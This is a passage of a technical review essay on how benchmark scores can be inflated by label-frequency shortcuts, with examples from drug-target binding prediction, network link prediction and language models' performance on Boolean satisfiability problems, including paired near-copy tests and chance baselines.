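The shuffle by itself supports the conclusion that a model can reach 0.84 on this test without any chemistry. This is weaker than Chatterjee and colleagues' conclusion that DeepPurpose disregards the structures, because a model trained on the correct structures could reach a similar score in a different way. Shuffling also lowered the score by 0.02, about four times the variation between test runs (0.004 to 0.005), so the correct structures probably helped a little.

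### Testing on unseen molecules

A model can't use label counts for a molecule that is absent from its training data, so Chatterjee and colleagues split the test by which molecules had appeared in training.

| Test pairs | DeepPurpose, AUC | Configuration model, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Both molecules in the training data | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Only the ligand in the training data | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Neither in the training data | 0.61 ± 0.074 | 0.50 |

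The baseline's AUC in the last row has to be 0.50 because it gives every unseen pair the same score. DeepPurpose's remaining lead of 0.11 is uncertain. The researchers divided the data into five parts and tested on each in turn. If ±0.074 is the standard deviation across the five tests, a rough 95% interval for DeepPurpose's average runs from 0.52 to 0.70. Even this is probably too narrow, since the five models were trained on much of the same data. DeepPurpose probably did better than chance on new molecules, but its advantage could be negligible or substantial.

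Part of that advantage could still come from label counts. Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026) point out in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* that a model can estimate an unseen protein's degree ratio from training proteins with similar sequences. If most of these relatives have positive labels, the model can give the unseen protein high scores. A stricter test would also remove the test proteins' close relatives from the training data.

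MolTrans, which represents molecular structure more elaborately than DeepPurpose, had the same weakness. Its AUC was 0.952 when both molecules had appeared in the training data and 0.572 ± 0.104 when neither had.

Common benchmarks still test models on many proteins that also appear in the training data. According to *Where Black-box Drug-Target Interaction Prediction Models Look* (2026), about 90% of the test proteins in the Gao benchmark also appear in its training set, compared with about 30% of the test drugs. Some of its proteins have more than 1,000 partners. A high score on Gao gives some evidence of how well a model performs on new drugs but little of how well it performs on new proteins.

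### Better negatives and pre-training

Chatterjee and colleagues' remedy, AI-Bind, changes both the training data and the model. To give molecules labels of both kinds, they generated more negative examples from the network of known binding pairs. A protein and a ligand that bind are one step apart in this network. If they don't bind but a partner of one binds to a partner of the other, they are three steps apart. Measured binding was weaker on average at greater distances, and beyond seven steps the average was too weak to count as binding. The researchers used random pairs seven steps apart as negatives for training, then dropped every molecule that still had labels of only one kind.

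The second change was to learn about molecular structure from much larger collections that have no binding labels. AI-Bind's best version, VecNet, uses numerical descriptions learned from 19.9 million compounds and 546,790 proteins. Only the last part of the model trains on binding data.

On unseen molecules in the new data, the models scored as follows.

| Model | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
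|---|---|---|
| Configuration model | 0.50 | 0.464 |
| MolTrans | 0.612 | 0.478 |
| DeepPurpose | 0.646 | 0.576 |
| VecNet | 0.75 | 0.718 |

VecNet's AUC is 0.10 higher than DeepPurpose's, a difference about three times the reported variation. This gap is the best evidence in the study that a model learned something transferable about binding. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from pre-training, because the two models also differ in design.

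The researchers report that VecNet improves on DeepPurpose by 24% in AUC and 74% in the area under the precision-recall curve. When both models are tested on the same data, the gains are 16% and 25%. The larger figures seem to come from comparing VecNet's results on the new data with DeepPurpose's on the original data. A constant score gives an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the share of positive pairs, so the configuration model's results imply that about 30% of the unseen test pairs were positive in the original data and 46% in the new data. Some of the 74% gain therefore comes from the higher share of positives.

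The new negatives did not remove the shortcut either. On familiar molecules, the configuration model still performed about as well as the deep models. Every molecule now had both positive and negative labels, but not in equal numbers.

Chatterjee and colleagues also checked VecNet with docking simulations, which estimate how well a ligand fits a protein, and this check needs a baseline too. They simulated VecNet's highest and lowest predictions for proteins related to COVID-19. Of the 84 top predictions, 74 counted as binding. Over all 128 simulated pairs, they report a recall of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.82, and they call the F1 excellent.

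These figures imply that 23 of the 44 bottom predictions also counted as binding, for a total of 97 out of 128, or 76%. At that base rate, a program that labelled every pair as binding would have an F1 of 0.86, higher than VecNet's. VecNet's predictions were still informative, since 88% of its top pairs counted as binding, compared with 52% of its bottom pairs. Its recall was 0.76 on binding pairs and 0.68 on the others, so its recall sum (the two added together, minus 1) is 0.44. The program that always answers "binding" has recalls of 1 and 0, so its recall sum is 0.

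Chatterjee, Ravandi and colleagues (2025) have since applied network-based negatives to pairs of proteins, in *Topology-driven negative sampling enhances generalizability in protein–protein interaction prediction*.

### Balance for each molecule

A dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative pairs can still contain molecules that are labelled mostly positive or mostly negative. Many researchers nonetheless try to avoid frequency effects by balancing the overall numbers. *Drug-Target Interaction Prediction via Hierarchical Sequential Cross-Attention* (2026), for example, describes a benchmark balanced this way as suitable for testing "without imbalance bias".

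Even when a data set has equal numbers of positives and negatives, a model can predict many of the labels from the drug alone. Ahmadian and colleagues used a data set with 1,923 known interactions between 708 drugs and 1,512 proteins, and researchers treat all other pairs as negative. A balanced selection adds 1,923 random negatives, or about 2.7 per drug. A drug with 20 known targets then has 20 positives and about 2.7 negatives, so its degree ratio, the share of its pairs that are positive, is 0.88. The ratio is about 0.27 for a drug with one known target and 0 for a drug with none.

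Ahmadian and colleagues tested MIDTI, a recent deep-learning model, on balanced selections like this one, after correcting a design flaw that had let information about the test pairs into its inputs. Baselines based only on degree ratios, including one that used just the protein's ratio, performed about as well as MIDTI.

The researchers then built test sets in which each molecule had roughly as many positives as negatives. They first chose negatives for molecules with a surplus of positives, then added and removed pairs at random, mostly keeping changes that improved the balance. If the balance is exact, a score based on one molecule alone has an AUC of 0.5, because every score occurs equally often among positives and negatives. The degree-ratio baselines fell close to chance, and MIDTI's score fell sharply towards theirs.

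Nobody has tested most of the "negative" pairs in this data set, so some may bind. Balancing adds more negatives for well-studied drugs with many known targets, and these negatives may be more likely to include undiscovered binding. Such mislabelled pairs would lower the score of even a good model. They can't fully explain the lower scores after balancing, though, because Ahmadian and colleagues found the same pattern in data with measured negatives. Degree-ratio baselines scored well on five data sets of viruses and the bacteria they infect, but their scores dropped substantially once each virus and bacterium was balanced. The drop was smaller in data on pairs of cancer drugs, where the degree ratios were less extreme.

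Their own training method, UnbiasNet, trains the model on a different balanced selection of examples in each pass through the data. It scored best on the tests balanced by molecule and stayed competitive on the ordinary ones. Training on a single balanced selection worked less well, probably because it left out too many examples.

Ahmadian and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test, because a degree ratio can reflect real biology. Some proteins bind to many different molecules, and a model should be able to use that. But a model that relies on the ratio will miss the few drugs that bind to a protein with mostly negative labels, and those may be the ones a researcher is looking for.

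### Predicting how tightly molecules bind

Some newer models predict binding strength instead of a yes-or-no label. For these models, the equivalent of a degree ratio is the average binding strength of a protein or its relatives.

Several earlier results suggested that such averages could predict binding well. *ToxBench* (2025) recounts a 2022 experiment in which a model given only the ligand reached a correlation of 0.749 with the measured binding strengths, while one given the interactions between protein and ligand reached 0.687. In *Robustly interrogating machine learning-based scoring functions*, a deliberately biased baseline called ProteinBias had the smallest errors of all the methods on a set of peptides (short chains of amino acids) excluded from training.

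Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026) examined two of the latest models, Boltz-2 and Nesso-1, in *MIRAGE*. They grouped proteins into families by sequence similarity. A predictor that gave every protein its family's average binding strength reached a correlation of 0.564, close to Nesso-1's 0.588. The comparison is approximate because the researchers generally ran Nesso-1 on a smaller set of pairs than the baselines.

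They then sorted the test pairs by how many structures of the protein's family were in PDBbind, a public collection of protein–ligand structures with measured binding strengths. As a control, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, without any data from the family it was tested on. All the correlations below cover the same limited range of binding strengths, because a wider range would by itself raise the correlation.

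| Structures in the family | Nesso-1 | Boltz-2 | Random forest | Nesso-1 after removing family averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | −0.030 | 0.259 | – |
| 2–5 | 0.225 | −0.007 | 0.264 | −0.046 |
| 6–20 | 0.378 | −0.008 | 0.257 | 0.315 |
| 21–80 | 0.421 | 0.420 | 0.254 | 0.467 |
| 81–300 | 0.437 | 0.371 | 0.196 | 0.446 |
| Over 300 | 0.551 | 0.585 | 0.177 | 0.536 |

Both new models do much better on well-studied families than on less-studied ones, while the random forest does slightly worse. On families with five structures or fewer, without the limit on binding strength, the random forest's correlation was 0.411 and Nesso-1's was 0.324. The random forest also had a higher correlation than Boltz-2, but on too few pairs to rule out chance.

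The last column shows that in large families, Nesso-1 could distinguish stronger from weaker binding within the same family, which a family average can't do. Some of this could still come from averages for individual proteins, since one family contains many different proteins. Nesso-1 couldn't make this distinction in families with two to five structures.

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues note that the number of public structures is only a proxy for what a model saw in training, and that less-studied families may be harder for other reasons. Their results therefore show where the models work but don't conclusively explain why. For a drug project on an unusual protein, the correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3 for rare families are a better guide to performance than the overall score.

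### Matching negatives on link counts

The same problem occurs wherever researchers test whether a model can predict missing links in a network, such as friendships or links between websites. The usual test hides some real links and mixes them with an equal number of random unconnected pairs. *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that this test favours models that rely on how many links a node has.

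A node with k links appears k times in the list of links, so a random link is k times as likely to include it as a node with one link. Random unconnected pairs include every node about equally often. Each node therefore has positives in proportion to k but about the same number of negatives, c. Its degree ratio is about k/(k + c), which rises with k. The simplest method that uses this, preferential attachment, scores a pair by multiplying the two nodes' link counts.

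Aiyappa and colleagues calculated how well this baseline should do if the logarithms of the link counts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Choosing nodes through links shifts the curve up by σ². The logarithm of a pair's score is the sum of two such values, so positive pairs score 2σ² higher on average than negative ones, and the difference between a random positive and a random negative has a standard deviation of 2σ. Their formula for the AUC then simplifies to

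AUC = Φ(σ)

where Φ(σ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below σ. The AUC is 0.69 for σ = 0.5, 0.84 for σ = 1 and 0.98 for σ = 2. The more unequal the link counts, the better the baseline does.

On 90 real networks, preferential attachment had an average AUC of 0.83 and ranked 13th out of 26 methods. Aiyappa and colleagues then drew the negatives from a list in which each node appears once for every link it has, so that well-connected nodes were as common among the negatives as among the positives. Preferential attachment fell to 0.54 and last place. Other methods also changed rank, and one graph neural network rose from 14th to second.

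*Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) repeated the test on eight networks. The score for preferential attachment, which uses only link counts, fell from 0.77 to 0.51. The score for a method that uses the neighbours each pair shares fell only from 0.922 to 0.853, so shared neighbours carry information beyond link counts.

Zhang and Zhao proposed a refinement of the shared-neighbour method that also uses each node's importance in the network. In the ordinary test, it improved the average AUC by 0.004. With matched negatives, it lowered the AUC by 0.011 and did worse on all eight networks. The gain in the ordinary test depended on the difference in link counts between positives and negatives.

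An even closer match is possible when links have a direction. In *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs*, Novák, Rečka and colleagues (2026) studied 2,067 links between 383 sites on Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. Two groups totalling 55 directory sites send out 94.8% of the links, and three quarters of the sites link to no others. A random unconnected pair therefore usually starts at a site with no outgoing links, so it is easy to recognise as a negative.

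| Choice of negatives | AUC of preferential attachment |
|---|---|
| Random unconnected pairs | 0.976 |
| Sites drawn in proportion to their link counts | 0.665 |
| Same source, and a target with a similar number of incoming links | 0.550 |

The last method comes close to pairing cases that differ only in the answer. Two graph autoencoders, neural networks that combined the sites' text with information about their links, still scored about 0.90 on it, so they had learned something beyond link counts, though the evidence comes from one small crawl. Most of that signal seems to come from the text. A version whose input features described only the text scored 0.907, compared with 0.769 for one whose features described only the links.

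Link counts can still be useful in practice even if they score low with matched negatives. Novák and colleagues also tested how well the models picked out the true target of a link from all possible sites. Preferential attachment placed it in the top ten 37% of the time, compared with 22% for a logistic regression that had scored higher on matched pairs (0.672 to 0.550). Aiyappa and colleagues, by contrast, found that rankings based on matched negatives agreed better with performance at recommending links. The two results may differ partly because Aiyappa and colleagues gave each node equal weight, whereas the 37% and 22% count every link equally, so a few large directories dominate them.

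## Logical satisfiability: when problem size gives away the answer

Researchers can turn a logic problem into a near-copy with the opposite answer, whereas those who study networks can only look for negatives that resemble the positives. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) used such near-copies to test language models whose scores on ordinary tests had looked good.

A satisfiability problem is a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that can each be true or false. The question is whether some choice of values meets every condition. This example has three clauses:

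1. A or B or not C
2. not A or B or C
3. not A or not B or not C

Making B true and C false satisfies all three clauses, whatever the value of A, so the formula is satisfiable. The three variables have eight possible combinations of values, and each clause rules out only one. Clause 1, for example, fails only when A and B are false and C is true. Eight different clauses would rule out every combination and make the formula unsatisfiable. Problems with three variables in each clause are called 3-SAT.

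### Why the number of clauses matters

To make a random 3-SAT formula, a program picks three different variables for each clause and puts "not" before each with probability one half. Each clause then rules out an eighth of all combinations. With N variables and L clauses, the average number of solutions is

2^N × (7/8)^L

With 75 variables, this average is over 20 million at 3.5 clauses per variable and less than 0.05 at 5.5. It drops below 1 at 5.19 clauses per variable, regardless of the number of variables.

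Most large formulas become unsatisfiable well before that, because a few formulas with very many solutions pull up the average. As the number of variables grows, the share of satisfiable formulas falls from near 1 to near 0 within an ever narrower band of ratios around 4.27. A method from statistical physics predicted this value long before anyone could prove it. Vorobyev (2026) showed in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* that large formulas with 4.268 clauses per variable are almost always unsatisfiable. A month later, Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026) lowered the bound to the predicted value, about 4.26678, in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*. They credit Carenini with proving that a fixed threshold exists.

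### A predictor that only counts

The threshold makes a very simple predictor possible. It divides the number of clauses by the number of variables and predicts "satisfiable" if the ratio is below 4.27 and "unsatisfiable" if it is above. It doesn't use information about which variables appear together or which are negated, so it relies only on the base rate of satisfiability for formulas with that ratio.

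A model that always guesses the more common answer at a given ratio of clauses to variables is right as often as that answer occurs. Its accuracy is close to 100% well away from the threshold and 50% where the two answers are equally common. With few variables, the range of ratios where both answers are common is wider, and its centre can shift.

Larger random formulas are harder to solve, but counting clauses and variables predicts their satisfiability more reliably, because the range of clause-to-variable ratios where the answer is uncertain narrows. High accuracy on large random formulas is therefore weak evidence of reasoning unless their ratios are close to the satisfiability threshold.

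### Twelve language models at five ratios

Zhang and colleagues gave 12 language models random formulas with 75 variables, 320 at each of the ratios 3.5, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5. Four of the models were versions of Claude, two were from DeepSeek and six were from OpenAI. MiniSat, a standard solver, supplied the correct answers.

At a ratio of 3.5, every formula was satisfiable. Zhang and colleagues describe all the formulas at 5.0 and above as unsatisfiable, but they also report that two models had a precision above zero on satisfiable formulas there, which is possible only if some were satisfiable. The table is approximate because they present the accuracies as curves.

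| Model or rule | Accuracy at 3.5 | Accuracy at 5.0 and 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 100% | near 0% |
| Counting predictor | 100% | near 100% |
| Eight of the twelve models | near 100% | near 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek's reasoning model | lower | about 33% |
| GPT-5 and o1 | lower | well above the other models |

The 33% figure follows from an F1 of about 0.5 on unsatisfiable formulas. If every formula is unsatisfiable, the answer "unsatisfiable" is always right, so precision is 1. An F1 of 0.5 then means a recall of one third. A program that answered "unsatisfiable" for a random third of the formulas would get the same F1.

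Eight models behaved almost like a program that always answers "satisfiable", so they did not use even the shortcut of counting clauses. At a ratio of 3.5, such a program has perfect accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Over all five ratios, it would be right about 20% to 60% of the time, depending on the mix at 4.0 and 4.5. The counting predictor would be right at least 80% of the time, since it is nearly perfect at three ratios and can choose the more common answer at the other two.

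Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the share of formulas that each model called satisfiable dropped sharply near the threshold, as the true share does. Only GPT-5's share fell steadily, and it did so later and more gradually than the true share. They conclude that the models do not behave like a solver. That conclusion is fair, but a matching drop would have been weak evidence that a model was solving the formulas, because the counting predictor reproduces the drop without solving anything.

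### Pairs that differ by one edit

To make the clause count misleading, Zhang and colleagues next collected unsatisfiable formulas with ratios between 3.5 and 4.0, where satisfiable ones are far more common. They used 70 formulas at each of 13 sizes, from 5 to 140 variables, though they tested only some models on the largest. The counting predictor gets every formula wrong. The models' accuracy fell sharply from 25 variables upwards. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, were more accurate than the others, but their accuracy also fell.

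This test has its own trivial solution, since a program that always answers "unsatisfiable" would score 100%. The researchers therefore gave each formula a satisfiable partner. They tried three kinds of edit in turn until MiniSat found a solution:

1. Add or remove a "not" before one variable in a randomly chosen clause.
2. Replace one variable in a clause with another.
3. Delete a clause.

The first two edits leave the clause ratio unchanged. Deleting a clause lowers it by 1/N, for example from 4.00 to 3.98 with 50 variables. Both ratios are below 4.27, so the counting predictor labels both formulas satisfiable and gets one wrong. A program given the exact clause counts used in the experiment could sometimes detect a deletion, but a language model shown one formula at a time doesn't have those counts.

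The satisfiable partners are also unusually difficult. Any solution of the edited formula must make the original clause false, or it would also solve the original, unsatisfiable formula. All three variables in that clause therefore have the same values in every solution. A typical satisfiable formula at these ratios constrains its variables far less, so a model could do well on ordinary formulas and still fail on these.

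### How guessing scores on pairs

A pair counts as correct only if the model labels both formulas correctly. Zhang and colleagues call the share of correct pairs the accurate differentiation rate. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.

Suppose instead that a program answers "satisfiable" at random with probability q. It is right about the satisfiable formula with probability q and about its partner with probability 1 − q. If the two guesses are independent, it is right about both with probability

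q(1 − q) = 1/4 − (q − 1/2)²

This peaks at 25% when q = 50%. With 70 pairs, a coin-flipping program would usually score between 15% and 35%.

Zhang and colleagues consider the paired score more faithful than accuracy. Pairing removes the counting shortcut, but the score still depends on how often a model gives each answer. A program that answers "satisfiable" to a random 72% of formulas scores 20%, while one that always answers "satisfiable" scores 0, though neither can distinguish satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. Differences between models that all score below 25% may therefore reflect only how evenly they split their guesses between the two answers.

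The recall sum avoids this problem because it is 0 for random guessing, however often the model guesses each label. On paired data, it equals the share of pairs a model gets entirely right minus the share it gets exactly backwards. Getting 20% of pairs right and none backwards would be evidence of some ability, but getting 20% right and 20% backwards would be no better than chance.

### Scores fall as formulas grow

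On the smallest formulas, paired scores were close to 1. With 25 or more variables, models without reasoning training typically had paired scores below 0.2, and every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of around 50%. An accuracy of 50% on pairs means a recall sum of 0, so ordinary accuracy also shows the failure once the formulas are paired.

Zhang and colleagues give these figures for GPT-5:

| Task | Variables or nodes | Paired score |
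|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 25 | 0.79 |
| 3-SAT, with about 20% of runs completed | 50 | 0.35 |
| The same 25-variable formulas as vertex cover problems | 25 in the formula | about 0.27 |
| Graph colouring | 30 | 0.60 |

At 25 variables, GPT-5 got about 55 of 70 pairs right. Even if it got all the others backwards, its recall sum would be 0.58, so it could clearly tell many of the formulas apart.

The result at 50 variables is much less certain. The score must cover only completed runs, because otherwise it would be at most about 0.20. If there were again 70 pairs, no more than about 14 were complete, and a coin-flipping program would get at least 5 of 14 pairs right about a quarter of the time. The runs that finished may also have been the easier ones. At this size, GPT-5 could be near chance or somewhat above it.

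In the graph colouring test, GPT-5's accuracy was 0.77 and its paired score was 0.60. Zhang and colleagues say this gap shows that accuracy overstates the model's ability, but it is about the gap we should expect if errors fell independently within pairs. GPT-5 recognised 76% of the colourable graphs and, as the other figures imply, about 78% of the rest, so with independent errors it would get 0.76 × 0.78, or 59%, of the pairs right.

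The models did better on 2-SAT, where each clause has only two variables and a fast exact method exists. GPT-5 performed well up to 50 variables, so it could handle formulas of that length when the logic was simpler. Claude Opus 4 failed on almost all pairs with more than 10 variables.

To test whether models reason the same way about different versions of a problem, the researchers translated the 3-SAT formulas into vertex cover problems, which ask whether a given number of nodes can touch every link in a network, and into puzzles about packing objects into a space. The models' answers matched their answers to the original formulas in 75.3% of cases for vertex cover and 80.2% for packing. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence of stable decision rules, but agreement should also be compared with a baseline. Two unrelated sets of guesses that are each "satisfiable" 89% of the time would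 agree in 80% of cases by chance.

### Asking for a solution

When a model answers "satisfiable", we can also ask it for values that satisfy the formula, which are easy to check. Label frequencies don't help a model find these values, and at 75 variables and a ratio of 3.5, random values satisfy a random formula less than once in a quadrillion tries. Zhang and colleagues asked models for such values and report in general terms that those with higher paired scores gave valid answers more often.

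Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) report results for seven open models on 2-SAT in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*. Their unsatisfiable formulas contain a loop of implications that forces a variable to be false if it is true and true if it is false. For each setting, they wrote ten formulas and worded each in six ways, for example as rules about locked doors or teams. The table shows five of the models.

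| Model | Unsatisfiable recognised, 10 clauses | Unsatisfiable recognised, 100 clauses | Satisfiable recognised, 10 clauses | Valid solution given, 10 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B Instruct | 1.7% | 20.0% | 100% | 1.7% |
| OLMo 32B | 95.0% | 51.7% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 96.7% | 45.0% | 100% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 98.3% | 76.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 95.0% | 40.0% | 100% | 83.3% |

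All five models correctly labelled every short satisfiable formula. Llama did so by labelling nearly every short formula satisfiable; it almost never identified an unsatisfiable one or produced a solution. The other four models usually found solutions, but they could also label a formula correctly without solving it. With 15 clauses, OLMo still labelled every satisfiable formula correctly but gave a valid solution for only 55% of them.

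A solution can't verify the answer "unsatisfiable", because that requires a proof that every combination of values fails. The drop at 100 clauses therefore needs a different check, such as a satisfiable near-copy of each formula.

### Accuracy across the threshold

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, tracked accuracy as the clause ratio rose from 1 to 11. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 on formulas with at most 10 variables. In the main version, each clause became a person's likes and dislikes, and the model had to choose a menu that satisfied everyone or return empty lists if no such menu existed.

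Accuracy was high at both ends and, for every model except R1, dropped to about 10% near the threshold. Hazra and colleagues conclude that the other models relied on statistical patterns that vanish near the threshold. For example, they suggest that a model may associate a long input with "unsatisfiable", which is another form of the counting predictor.

If a model only has to say whether a solution exists, this curve fits their explanation, because the counting predictor's accuracy also falls and then recovers. But a partly competent solver could produce the same dip, since formulas near the threshold need more search.

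When the model has to supply a menu, formulas with few clauses per variable are also easier because random values are more likely to satisfy them. With 10 variables, random values satisfy 26% of formulas with 10 clauses, 7% of those with 20, and only 0.3% of those with 43, near the threshold. A model's success rate can therefore fall steeply as clauses are added, even if its ability doesn't change.

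Where half the formulas are unsatisfiable, always returning an empty list would score 50%. A model with 10% accuracy there can have recognised at most a fifth of the unsatisfiable formulas, and must have returned menus that didn't work for the rest. So these models were not simply calling difficult formulas unsatisfiable, at least in that region.

R1 gives better evidence of search. Its accuracy on satisfiable formulas was about the same whether they had many solutions or few, while the other models did better when there were many. In its written steps, R1 also tried values and backtracked when it reached a contradiction. It still made errors, such as overlooking a clause. It also often answered correctly that a solution existed without finding one, and a frequency-based guess could produce some of those correct answers.

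R1 was also nearly perfect on 2-SAT. Only 4,860 of the 29,600 formulas in that data set are satisfiable, so always answering that no solution exists would be right about 84% of the time. Hazra and colleagues plot the results by ratio, so readers can examine the region where that answer fails.

They also had GPT-4 Turbo translate the menu puzzles into formulas for MiniSat to solve. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% at every ratio. The model could evidently interpret the puzzles but had trouble solving them on its own.

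### Sampling where both answers are equally likely

Experimenters can also weaken the counting predictor by using only formulas near the threshold. Richardson and Sabharwal (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, mostly chose ratios at which 40% to 60% of formulas are satisfiable, so counting is right at most 60% of the time on those formulas. They turned the formulas into English rules such as "If carrot and not steak then apples" and trained two language models, T5 and RoBERTa, to label them.

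T5 averaged 93.4% on formulas with 5 to 12 variables, far higher than counting alone could achieve. In a smaller experiment with 10-variable training formulas, T5 scored 86.4% on hard formulas after training near the threshold, 78.7% after training on a wide range of ratios, and 77.1% after training only on the extremes. Training near the threshold also gave the best accuracy on easy formulas.

Earlier tests had made such models look stronger. After training on RuleTaker, a benchmark of simple rules in English, T5 scored 97.5% on it but 57.7% on hard problems in the same style, where always giving the same answer would score 50%.

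The researchers then tested T5 on formulas larger than any in its training data.

| Variables | Accuracy on hard formulas | Accuracy on easy formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (largest in training) | 88.5% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 80.7% | 86.5% |
| 30 | 72.7% | 84.9% |
| 40 | 61.4% | 69.8% |
| 50 | 51.8% | 59.1% |

With primes, a model's score fell along with the base rate. But the base rate of the hard formulas stays near 50%, so it can't explain why the model's score fell to 51.8%. The model's method stopped working on larger inputs, perhaps partly because the texts were longer than those in its original training.

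The easy formulas come from the extremes of the range, where counting is highly accurate, yet T5 scored only 59.1% on those with 50 variables. It had not learned a counting rule that worked at that size. Training near the threshold did little to favor such a rule, because the clause ratio barely predicted the answer there.

In *Natural Language Satisfiability*, Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025) applied the same idea to five kinds of English sentence, from "Every artist is a beekeeper" to sentences with verbs and pronouns. They kept combinations of sentence and word counts at which 35% to 65% of problems were satisfiable, and balanced the labels overall. After training, T5's accuracy ranged from 88.3% on the simplest kind to 70.1% on the most complex. Of the three chat models tested without training on the task (GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2), only GPT-4 scored reasonably above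 chance.

As in the drug data, labels that are balanced overall can still be unbalanced within groups. Unless the researchers also balanced the labels for every combination of counts, a program that used only those counts could score up to about 65%. T5's 70.1% is above that limit, but its 58.0% on larger problems of the most complex kind is below it.

Sampling near the threshold also leaves other cues. For example, a formula is easier to satisfy if most variables appear mainly with "not" or mainly without it, and a model could learn to measure that. Pairs of formulas that differ by a single edit remove most of this advantage too, because the edit hardly changes how often variables appear with or without "not".

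### What newer models have done

The models in these studies, including GPT-5 and Qwen3-Next 80B, date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't cover models released in 2026. Newer systems have produced major results about satisfiability itself. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method, discovered by an internal Claude model, whose running time grows more slowly than any fixed exponential in the number of variables. Many computer scientists had assumed that no such method existed.

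*The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* (2026) reports that OpenAI produced a second proof that the random threshold exists. It also says that its author asked ChatGPT Astra how to identify the threshold's location and received an argument that combined the recent proofs.

Proving theorems about formulas is a different task from deciding whether a particular 50-variable formula has a solution, so we can't infer from these achievements how the newer models would score on pairs. Zhang and colleagues have published their formulas and scripts, so the test is easy to repeat. Anyone who repeats it should also record how many pairs each model gets backwards and how many it fails to finish, because both figures are needed to interpret GPT-5's 0.35.
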